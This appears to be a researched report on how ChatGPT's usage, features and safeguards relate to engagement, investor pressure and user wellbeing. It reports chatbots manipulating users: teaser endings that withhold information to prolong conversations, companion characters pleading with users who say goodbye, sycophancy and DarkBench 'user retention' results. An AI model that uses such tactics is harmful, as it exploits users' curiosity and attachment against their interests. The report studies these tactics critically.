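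The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Less than a third of the increase came from new users with different interests, David Deming, who co-wrote the study, said in his newsletter, forklightning. Most of it came from existing users, who increasingly turned to ChatGPT for personal matters. Someone who uses it for recipes, homework and exercise plans has more reasons to open it each day than someone who uses it only to edit reports.

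Personal use is usually not for companionship. About 29% of all messages were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, and 24% were requests for information. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. This is good evidence that emotional conversation was not the main source of ChatGPT's growth.

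But at the volume of June 2025, 1.9% is still about 50 million messages a day. Message counts also don't show how many people sent them, since 50 million people might each send one or one million people might each send fifty. The sample left out users under 18, people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations, which may well include some of the most intimate ones.

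### Visits and minutes

OpenAI doesn't regularly publish visits or minutes per user, so outsiders rely on other companies' estimates. According to Grant, American users' daily time in the ChatGPT app reached a record 28 minutes on 30 July 2025, then fell to 20.5 minutes by late October. Among Gen Z users, it fell from 31 minutes to 18.

TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* reports from the same company's data that since July, time per daily user in the United States had fallen 22.5% and sessions per daily user 20.7%. The average session was therefore only about 2% shorter, so most of the drop in time came from users opening the app less often.

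Over the same months, fewer Americans were abandoning the app. TechCrunch attributed this to ChatGPT keeping its core users and attracting fewer people who tried it briefly and left. Retention can improve while people visit less often, so a company that tracked only churn would have missed the decline in visits.

Over a longer period, the time each user spent in the app hardly changed. Epoch AI reports that users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. Weekly users rose by about 60% between April and the end of the year. The 17-minute estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the fall that Apptopia measured, because use could have risen until July and then dropped back, or the two figures may cover different countries.

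The ways these companies collect data limit what they can detect:

- **Apptopia's panel** covers phones. A student who used the app during the summer and a laptop in October would appear to have lost interest. ChatGPT's web traffic peaked that October, so some of the fall among young people may be a change of device.
- **Similarweb's figures** cover websites and miss the app. Its estimate of ChatGPT's traffic grew only about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while weekly users roughly tripled. Taken alone, it would suggest that each person had cut their visits by half.
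- **Early estimates** could be badly wrong. Two months after ChatGPT's release, people with access to the real figures put its users at more than 30 million, while a widely repeated estimate from Similarweb was 100 million. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the smaller number much more reliable.
- **OpenAI's own counts** have a problem too. Chatterji and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts accounts, or browser cookies when people don't log in. One person with a phone and a laptop can count twice, so a billion weekly users means somewhat fewer than a billion people.

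Trends from a single tracking company are more trustworthy than its absolute numbers, because many of its errors stay the same from month to month.

More minutes of use don't necessarily make a chatbot more successful. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Claude's users spent 34.7 minutes a day on it, more than users of any other AI app, although Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT. Claude's popularity for coding and other long tasks could explain much of that time.

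The growth in usage in 2024 and 2025 seems to have come mostly from more people using ChatGPT, with a smaller rise in messages per person. There is little sign in the figures that OpenAI was getting people to stay longer, and in the United States people were visiting less often by the autumn. That decline came just as OpenAI set its goal for daily users, so it is a plausible reason for the goal. These outside estimates of app use end in January 2026, before the first ads, so they can't show whether advertising changed how people used ChatGPT.

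### Pressure from investors

ChatGPT's market share fell even as its number of users grew. Nolan reports that Apptopia put ChatGPT at 69.1% of chatbot app use in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later, and she warns that a continued decline could complicate a stock-market listing. About one in five people who used AI apps was using more than one, so a rival no longer had to persuade someone to leave ChatGPT to take some of their visits.

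By June 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, while its sales were running at about $24 billion a year, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. That valuation, about 35 times annual sales, makes sense only if sales increase many times over. OpenAI had also said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on data centers and chips.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed its annual revenue target for 2025 and several monthly targets in 2026, and that more subscribers were cancelling than it had expected. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told colleagues that the company might struggle to pay for computing if revenue didn't grow faster, according to City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO*. Altman and Friar responded that they were "aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

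OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, a week after Anthropic announced its own filing, Bonifacic reports. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, because observers expected the market to value it at less than $1 trillion. It has since chosen to wait. The delay gives OpenAI more time to improve its figures, but it also extends the period in which managers know investors will soon examine them.

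No public evidence shows that OpenAI's planned stock market listing has changed how ChatGPT behaves, but there is an economic argument that it could. Public companies report results every three months, and their share price can fall the same day if they miss expectations. A change that brought people back more often this quarter but disappointed them over the next two years would improve several reports before it hurt one. Quarterly reporting would therefore weaken OpenAI's case for using return visits as a measure, because that case depends on tracking them over many months.

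A listing would also give outsiders better information. American securities rules don't prescribe any particular user metric, so OpenAI would not automatically have to publish daily users, minutes or churn. But under guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, companies should discuss the key measures their managers use to run the business if these would matter to investors. They should also define each such measure they publish, explain how they calculate it, and disclose any change in the method. If OpenAI's managers still steer ChatGPT by daily active users, the company would struggle to justify a filing with only weekly ones. It would also have to describe known trends that could materially affect revenue, which might include subscriber cancellations. The draft it submitted in June is confidential, but OpenAI must publish a version before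 it can sell shares to the public.

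## Which ChatGPT features prompt people to return or keep talking?

Some ChatGPT features invite another message, some bring people back the next day, and others make it harder to switch to a rival. Nearly all of them are also useful, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI designed them to hold attention. The teasers that appeared at the end of answers in early 2026 are the hardest to explain by usefulness, and OpenAI cut them back soon after users complained.

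Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The last column is a judgment about which measure each feature would most plausibly raise. "Cost of leaving" means the time, money or convenience a user would lose by switching to another assistant.

| Feature | Launch | State on 30 October 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing offers | Gradual | Reduced in March and May 2026 | Session length |
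| Memory of past chats | April 2025 | Active and expanded | Cost of leaving |
| Personalities and warmth controls | August 2025 | Active | Return visits |
| Scheduled tasks | January 2025 | Active, on the free plan since August 2026 | Return visits |
| Pulse | September 2025 | Withdrawn in mid-2026 | Return visits |
| Group chats | November 2025 | Closed to new groups since July 2026 | Return visits |
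| Adult mode | Planned for December 2025 | Not launched | Session length |
| Redesigned app | July 2026 | Active | Cost of leaving |

### Closing offers and teasers

ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do something else, such as turning a recipe into a shopping list. The offer can save the user from working out the next step and typing it. It can also prolong the conversation after the user already has what they needed.

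In March 2026, users noticed more manipulative follow-up offers. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes a writer who asked about heart valve replacement and got a complete answer, followed by a list of further topics that included famous people who had had the operation. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without revealing it. Unlike an ordinary offer, this teaser doesn't tell users what they would get. The mistake belongs in the answer if it matters to someone about to get the haircut.

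On 16 March, nine days after the Reddit discussion that MediaCat reported, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for all users and said the new model asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI published no measurements of either change.

OpenAI didn't explain in its release notes where the teasers came from. The models may have learned them in training because users rewarded them. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post from the same month, argues instead that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's system prompt. Its author sent varied requests to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without a system prompt, and found no teasers in 864 answers. There were also none in another 450 answers from GPT-5 models to a question about raking a yard, which had often produced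 teasers in ChatGPT. The teasers also seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once, and the author could no longer reproduce them on 17 March.

The explanation is plausible, but the author used users' posts to infer when the teasers began and calls that part speculative. Training might also have made the models likely to produce teasers with only slight encouragement from a system prompt. This explanation makes the teasers easier to remove but no more innocent, since people write system prompts. To judge the motive, an outsider would need to see the old prompt and any A/B test OpenAI used to approve it.

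In the same test, GPT-5.3's chat model made ordinary offers of extra work in 19% of its answers and the small GPT-5.4 mini in 71%, compared with 16% to 18% for Anthropic's models and 6% to 7% for Google's. So OpenAI's models make such offers even without instructions from the company, and so do other companies' models.

The offers have been hard to turn off. In *About follow up response generated for a question asked*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that closing suggestions distracted them from their own question, and someone replied that a setting could turn the suggestions off. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that a setting that appeared to do this didn't stop the offers, and neither did a custom instruction not to ask follow-up questions. They stopped only after a blunter instruction never to end a response with a question.

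OpenAI has also released features that shorten conversations. In April 2026, it introduced Fast answers, which gives a prepared reply to common factual questions. Since August, ChatGPT has checked whether users are still there when a background voice conversation seems inactive, and it ends the session if they don't respond. But in August OpenAI also announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go users, so they can keep accepting ChatGPT's closing offers without reaching a limit.

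### Memory

ChatGPT could originally carry only a short list of saved facts from one conversation to the next. In April 2025, OpenAI let it also draw on the content of past chats, according to a timeline by Digital Applied (2026). This saves people from repeating themselves, which is reason enough for OpenAI to offer the feature. OpenAI later acknowledged that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

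OpenAI has since made memory more automatic. In October 2025 ChatGPT began prioritizing saved details, based partly on how recent they were and how often the user discussed the subject. In May 2026 it began using connected Gmail accounts for some subscribers. A June upgrade let ChatGPT update its memories automatically, starting with Plus and Pro users in the United States, with Free and Go users to follow.

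Memory makes switching harder because a rival starts without the information ChatGPT has saved. Suppose Clara has planned her family's meals with ChatGPT for a year. Its memory now includes her daughter's peanut allergy, her husband's night shifts, and the recipes nobody finished. A new assistant might suggest a dish with peanuts. If giving it the same information would take Clara four hours, and she values her time at $15 an hour, switching costs her $60. A rival worth $5 a month more to her would take a year to make up for that.

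A ChatGPT user switching to a rival can reduce the work involved by exporting her conversations from ChatGPT's settings and copying the summary page that lists what it remembers about her. If that cut the work to one hour, the rival would make up for it in three months. But the export contains only text. The new assistant would have to find the important details in a year of conversations, and she would have to set up her scheduled tasks and connected accounts again.

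Memory can therefore make users less likely to leave without increasing the time they spend on ChatGPT, and Clara might stay even if a rival's answers were better. Users can still leave, and many people who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude later kept only Claude. But they had already used Claude, so switching was probably easier for them than it would be for Clara.

Users can turn memory off, delete what it contains, and see some of the sources behind a personalized answer. OpenAI also gives them reasons to leave memory on. In December 2025, it offered "Your Year with ChatGPT", a summary of each person's conversations and usage, only to people who had memory and chat history turned on and had used ChatGPT enough during the year.

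### Personalities and warmth controls

OpenAI introduced selectable personalities with GPT-5 in August 2025. Turley called the feature "a small step" when Heath asked him about users' attachment to GPT-4o, and said he liked Robot, one of the less warm options. By November, the choices included Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. In December, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, lists and emojis.

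A personality that suits someone may bring them back more often, and a warm one may make them reluctant to leave. But the same menu offers brisker styles, which could shorten sessions. Someone who uses ChatGPT to check contracts, for example, has good reason to prefer the Efficient style.

ChatGPT's default personality probably matters more than the other styles users can choose, because many people never change their settings. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality "more conversational". Two months later, it retired the Nerdy style and moved the people who had chosen it to the default. If OpenAI published how many users turn ChatGPT's warmth up and how many turn it down, outsiders could see whether the default is warmer than people want.

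### Scheduled tasks, Pulse and dots

Scheduled tasks let users ask ChatGPT to do something at a set time, such as send a reminder or a weekly list of job openings. OpenAI redesigned them in June 2026 and added tasks that monitor websites or connected apps and notify the user only if there is something worth reporting. Since August, free users have been able to keep three active tasks, each running at most once a day.

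A notification is the most direct way to bring someone back, but a good monitoring task can make ChatGPT more useful while reducing visits. Someone waiting for concert tickets might ask ChatGPT about them every day for a month. With a monitoring task, they would visit once to set it up and once when notified that the tickets were on sale.

Pulse was more likely to create a daily habit. OpenAI launched it on 25 September 2025 for Pro subscribers who had memory and chat history switched on. ChatGPT used their past chats and feedback to choose subjects, researched them overnight, and presented visual summaries the next day. Someone following a medical trial might find this useful, but it could also give people a reason to open ChatGPT on days when they had no question.

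In June 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Pulse and gave Pro users 14 more days of access. People who want a daily briefing can now ask ChatGPT to schedule one, which is easier to defend because the user chooses to receive it. Pulse was only available to Pro subscribers, so it can't explain much of the growth in ChatGPT's user base of hundreds of millions.

OpenAI then introduced agents that contact people more freely. In September 2026 it launched dots, agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. A month later it began testing text messages from dots to American Pro users, including unprompted updates that "may be relevant". Whether these messages help or distract people depends on how OpenAI judges relevance. If it trains dots to send whatever gets the most replies, they could learn to send messages that make people curious without helping them.

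### Group chats and adult mode

In November 2025, OpenAI began testing group chats in New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The feature let several people talk to ChatGPT together, so friends planning a holiday could compare hotels without copying answers back and forth. It could also have increased return visits, because each friend's message gave the others a reason to open the app, and one person could not easily switch to a rival without the rest of the group.

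OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining group chats on 9 July 2026 without giving a reason, though existing groups can continue for now. This decision is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because group chats may have been unpopular. Dropping a successful social feature might suggest that OpenAI cares about more than daily visits. OpenAI still offers shared projects, which create some of the same dependence on other people's accounts.

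Adult mode has had less effect because OpenAI hasn't launched it. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to predict which users are under 18, which would help keep such content from minors. But OpenAI lists no adult mode in its release notes through 30 October 2026.

Romance novelists and other adults may want help with legal sexual content, which is an ordinary reason to offer a mode that allows it. Sexual role play could also lead to much longer sessions and stronger attachment than most uses of ChatGPT.

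### The redesign

In June 2026, OpenAI was preparing its biggest overhaul of ChatGPT since 2022, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI is going public and overhauling ChatGPT at the same time* (2026). OpenAI wanted to combine coding tools, agents and other companies' services in a "superapp". It released the new desktop app on 9 July with three parts: Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, and Codex for software. The app is available on all plans, but at launch Free and Go users didn't get Work on the web or phones.

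This design could reduce the time people spend in ChatGPT. Someone who asks Work to compare insurance policies can leave while it does the job. The main effect on engagement is probably that ChatGPT becomes harder to replace. By October, people could keep files and presentations in ChatGPT, connect bank accounts and medical records, and use their ChatGPT account to log in to other services. Clara could replace a meal planner in an afternoon, but moving all of that would take her much longer.

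In August, OpenAI began ranking plugins, which add tools and connected apps to ChatGPT, by whether people keep using them after installation. This treats continued use as a sign of quality. It is a better guide than the number of installations because it excludes plugins that people try once and abandon. But like return visits, continued use can also reflect habit.

### What tests of retention tactics have found

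*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of chatbots for manipulative design. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulation, including sycophancy and favoritism toward the developer's own products. Three of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged the answers. One of the six kinds, user retention, covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is.

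| Model | Answers showing "user retention" |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 84% |
| Average of all 14 models | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% |

The difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that developers have considerable control over this behavior. The percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT tries to befriend its users, because the prompts deliberately invited it to. Kran and colleagues also couldn't test the private system prompts that shape ChatGPT's replies. The category's name is misleading too, since they neither measured whether anyone stayed longer nor counted closing offers. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so these scores are weak evidence about the current product.

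Research on companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot character, gives better evidence that a few words can prolong a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied these apps because they differ from general assistants such as ChatGPT. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with an app's character and said goodbye. On five popular apps, characters answered 37.4% of 1,000 farewells with a manipulative message, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, sent no manipulative messages in response to 200 farewells.

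They then asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants could leave after its reply or stay for up to ten more minutes. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained much of this effect.

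This tactic closely resembles the haircut teaser: in both, the chatbot hints at information and withholds it. The comparison is imperfect, because ChatGPT's teasers followed an answer and the experiment's participants were paid to talk to a companion chatbot. Still, the experiment suggests that a teaser can add messages without making the conversation more enjoyable.

In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. That supports OpenAI's argument that a subscription company has reason to care about more than session length. But needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest reactions, so a company could respond to cancellations by no longer pleading with users and still find it profitable to arouse their curiosity as they leave.

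### How to tell a helpful prompt from one that holds attention

A prompt from ChatGPT is helpful if it gets people to their goal sooner or leads to something they still value later. If it does neither and only adds messages, it just holds their attention. We can't tell which kind a prompt is by counting how many people accept it, because people may accept a teaser more often than an honest suggestion.

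OpenAI could test whether closing offers help people or only keep them talking by randomly giving them one of three versions of the same answer. The first would end without an offer, the second would close with an offer or teaser, and the third would include the extra information from the start. If people who got the third version were just as satisfied a week later as those who got the second, and had sent fewer messages, the closing line only kept people talking. For larger tasks, OpenAI could count the messages people needed to finish. If travelers needed eight messages to plan a trip without offers and six with them, the offers saved work.

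Whether people switch a feature off is also informative, but only if the switch works and they know about it. Few people search through settings, so a low opt-out rate may just reflect inattention. Asking a random group of users to choose, with neither option preselected, would be better.

| Evidence | Helpful prompt | Attention-holding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages needed to finish the task | Fewer | No change |
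| Messages after the task is finished | Little change | More |
| Choice when neither option is preselected | Most keep it | Many decline it |
| Judgment a week later | Worth having | Not worth the time |

OpenAI already uses people's choices in this way for at least one setting. In September 2026, it changed the default for newly connected health data so that ChatGPT could use the data without asking each time. It justified the change by reporting that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen that option. Its release notes contain no similar figure for closing offers.

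## Do OpenAI's wellbeing safeguards limit engagement?

OpenAI's wellbeing safeguards probably don't limit engagement much. Most of them change ChatGPT's replies to people in distress or alert someone else to a crisis, and few give people a reason to use ChatGPT less. The change most likely to have reduced visits was a default model that flattered people less, and OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer again after users complained. OpenAI's posts about break reminders include no data on whether the reminders shorten sessions.

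### What OpenAI learned about heavy users

In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment. That autumn, its safety researchers and the MIT Media Lab began two studies, which they published in early 2025.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users were people who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day, and the study followed about 6,000 of them for three months. A language model checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name, so that nobody had to read them. Heavy users' conversations contained more of these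 signs, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

The researchers also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who closed the pop-up and people who only used the phone app, where voice mode had started.

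*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the second study, was a randomized trial. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject).

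People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use. But participants chose how long to talk, so this link doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for problems that began during the study. For example, if a participant's partner left him in the second week, the breakup could make him lonelier and also lead him to talk to ChatGPT for longer each evening.

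The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized less over the month, but the holidays could have caused either change. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

People randomly assigned to text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day talking with ChatGPT, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive one, so a design choice can lengthen use. At the same daily duration, people with the expressive voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people who typed. But this is weaker evidence than the difference in minutes, because the mode affected duration, and adjusting for duration undoes some of the benefit of randomizing.

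### What happened when people stopped

Better evidence about causation came in November 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning each person to two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

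ChatGPT use therefore probably makes regular users slightly lonelier, though the evidence has weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which could have influenced their answers. In addition, 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

The effect was no larger for people who used AI for more time each day, but it was larger for people whose ChatGPT accounts were older. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that time spent is itself what causes the harm, though it can't show whether light use is harmless, because everyone in it used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

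Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. During the break from it, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. The loneliness seems to come partly from ordinary, useful visits to ChatGPT, which OpenAI treats as a sign of success. The company's safeguards deal with crises and unhealthy attachment, so they would not address this effect.

### Break reminders

Since 4 August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a pop-up during long sessions with the text "is this a good time for a break?" The version OpenAI published has buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", but none for ending the conversation. OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, and said it would keep adjusting the timing so that reminders "feel natural and helpful".

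The reminders were still in use in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. OpenAI has not reported in its safety posts how many people see them, how many stop, or how soon those people come back.

A pop-up that people can dismiss in a second probably won't change their habits much, since an enforced two-week break from AI didn't clearly do so in a trial by Zhao and colleagues. Afterward, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups over the following two weeks.

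A reminder also affects time spent more than return visits. Suppose Ben, who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every Sunday, sees one after 90 minutes. If he stops and finishes the conversation on Monday, he spends the same total time but uses ChatGPT on two days a week instead of one. If he never finishes it, OpenAI loses 90 minutes of use, for which a subscriber would have paid nothing extra, and saves the cost of about 30 replies. Anna, who asks one quick question each morning, would never see a reminder.

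Yet frequent users may be more at risk of dependence than people with long sessions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots differed from others in how often they used chatbots and how their use had changed over time, but not in session length. The study relied on self-reports and can't establish cause. If the pattern holds, OpenAI's reminders respond to the wrong signal by targeting long sessions, and a high return rate could partly reflect dependence.

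OpenAI could measure the effect of break reminders by withholding them from a random half of the people due to see one. It would need to compare total use over the following week as well as the length of that session, because a reminder might shorten one session without reducing overall use.

### Changing the replies

Training a model not to encourage dependence influences every reply, and users can't dismiss it as they can a reminder.

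OpenAI described its main changes on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies and rated the model's. It had also started routing sensitive conversations from other models to a safer one, but gave no separate results for this change. Someone who chose a model for its warmth may dislike the switch, so routing could reduce visits from OpenAI's most attached users.

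The third change added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI estimated that in conversations showing signs of such reliance, the October model gave about 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies than the August version of GPT-5.

OpenAI's safeguards showed less improvement when clinicians judged the replies than in its automated test. The automated test, which used difficult cases, showed a 94% drop in unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance. Experts who judged 507 replies found 42% fewer unsatisfactory ones than from GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the first GPT-5. The two tests used different comparisons, so the figures needn't match. But experts reviewing the same reply agreed on whether it was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people guessing at random between two options would agree half the time. Both tests found an improvement,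 but its size is uncertain.

None of these tests measured whether people went on to use ChatGPT less. A reply can satisfy OpenAI's rules and still keep the conversation going. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers it to real people that it wants to add to the good things the user gets from people, not replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. That question invites another message, although the reply may be good support for a lonely person, who might take a curt ending as rejection.

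In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't tell people what to do about big personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, but should help them think it through by asking questions. This makes flattering or reckless advice less likely, and probably makes the conversation longer.

OpenAI's safety training can become less effective in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that violates its rules after many messages. By October that year, it claimed more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. However, a model it released in August 2026 did worse than its predecessor in long simulated conversations about self-harm. If safeguards fail more often as a conversation grows, limiting its length would be a safety measure, but OpenAI has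 chosen to suggest breaks and improve the replies instead.

### How many people are affected?

OpenAI also estimated how many users show signs of serious problems. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025 and the 1.2 billion OpenAI reported in 2026. The last column assumes the rates haven't changed.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People in October 2025 | People at 1.2 billion users |
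|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

We can't add up the rows, because one person can show several signs and appear in more than one row. The rows also aren't diagnoses, because OpenAI's system looks for signs in what people type, and some people write about symptoms they don't have or never mention the ones they do.

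Rarity makes these estimates very sensitive to mistakes. The share of users that a detector flags is

true share × share of true cases it catches + (1 − true share) × share of other users it flags by mistake.

Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are unhealthily attached to ChatGPT, and the detector catches 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, that adds 999 people, so it flags 0.18% of all users and more than half of them are false alarms. If it instead wrongly flags 0.2% of the others, it flags 0.28% of all users, although the number who are unhealthily attached hasn't changed.

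OpenAI compares detection to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It doesn't say in the post whether it corrected the published percentages for false alarms. The true figures could also be higher, because the detector misses cases and a weekly figure leaves out people whose crisis came in another week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes people who might be vulnerable, not people in a crisis.

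The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. This count is far smaller than OpenAI's because journalists had to find each case and learn what had happened, whereas OpenAI's system counted possible signs in a sample of conversations. The reporters' cases show how serious the harm can be, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. OpenAI's percentages give a rough idea of how many users may be in trouble, but not how many of them ChatGPT made worse, since psychosis and suicidal thoughts also occur in people who have never used a chatbot.

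### Outside tests

Independent testers agree that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that tested both in October 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. But it could not recognize a harmful pattern that developed over many exchanges. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. It still did poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots, the problem most closely related to engagement.

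The same month, the child-safety group Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, despite its better guardrails. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but often failed to recognize other mental health conditions. The tests described earlier, which covered delusions and unhealthy dependence in later models, had more encouraging results.

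### Teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of severe distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which users are under 18, and in August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically for known or suspected teenagers.

Starting the new protections automatically avoids a problem with parental controls. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that these controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. But some of the new protections still depend on a linked parent. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that teenagers without one get no parental alerts and have to set Study Hours and Quiet Hours themselves.

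These time settings could reduce use more directly than anything OpenAI has built for adults. Their effect will depend largely on how many parents link accounts, because a teenager who wants to talk to ChatGPT at midnight is unlikely to set Quiet Hours. OpenAI also gives up advertising revenue from anyone it predicts is under 18, including adults it mistakes for minors.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch. Some test accounts were registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, and others were registered to 17-year-olds and unlinked. In October 2026, the group called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The rating concerns safety and doesn't measure whether teenagers use ChatGPT less.

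### Expert advice and the additions of 2026

OpenAI announced plans for an advisory group in August 2025 and later set up its Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members are outside experts on mental health and on how people use computers. After Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotic conversations, the company said it would ask the council how they might affect users. It's unclear whether the council's advice contributed to the delay of adult mode. Futurism's *OpenAI Says It Will Let Users Add Trusted Contacts* describes the council and OpenAI's network of clinicians as "internally-regulated". The council can recommend changes that reduce use, but OpenAI decides whether to make them.

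OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, lets an adult name someone for the company to alert in a crisis. The contact has a week to accept. If ChatGPT later detects a serious risk of self-harm, it tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A trained employee then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. The alert mentions a concern about self-harm but includes none of the conversation.

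The feature protects only people who set it up. The public broadcaster NPR found it hard to locate and thought that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Futurism raises the deeper problem that some people confide in ChatGPT precisely because they don't want anyone they know to find out. Futurism also noted early in 2026 that OpenAI didn't warn new users that heavy use might harm their mental health. Such a warning would be easy to display, but it might put some people off using ChatGPT.

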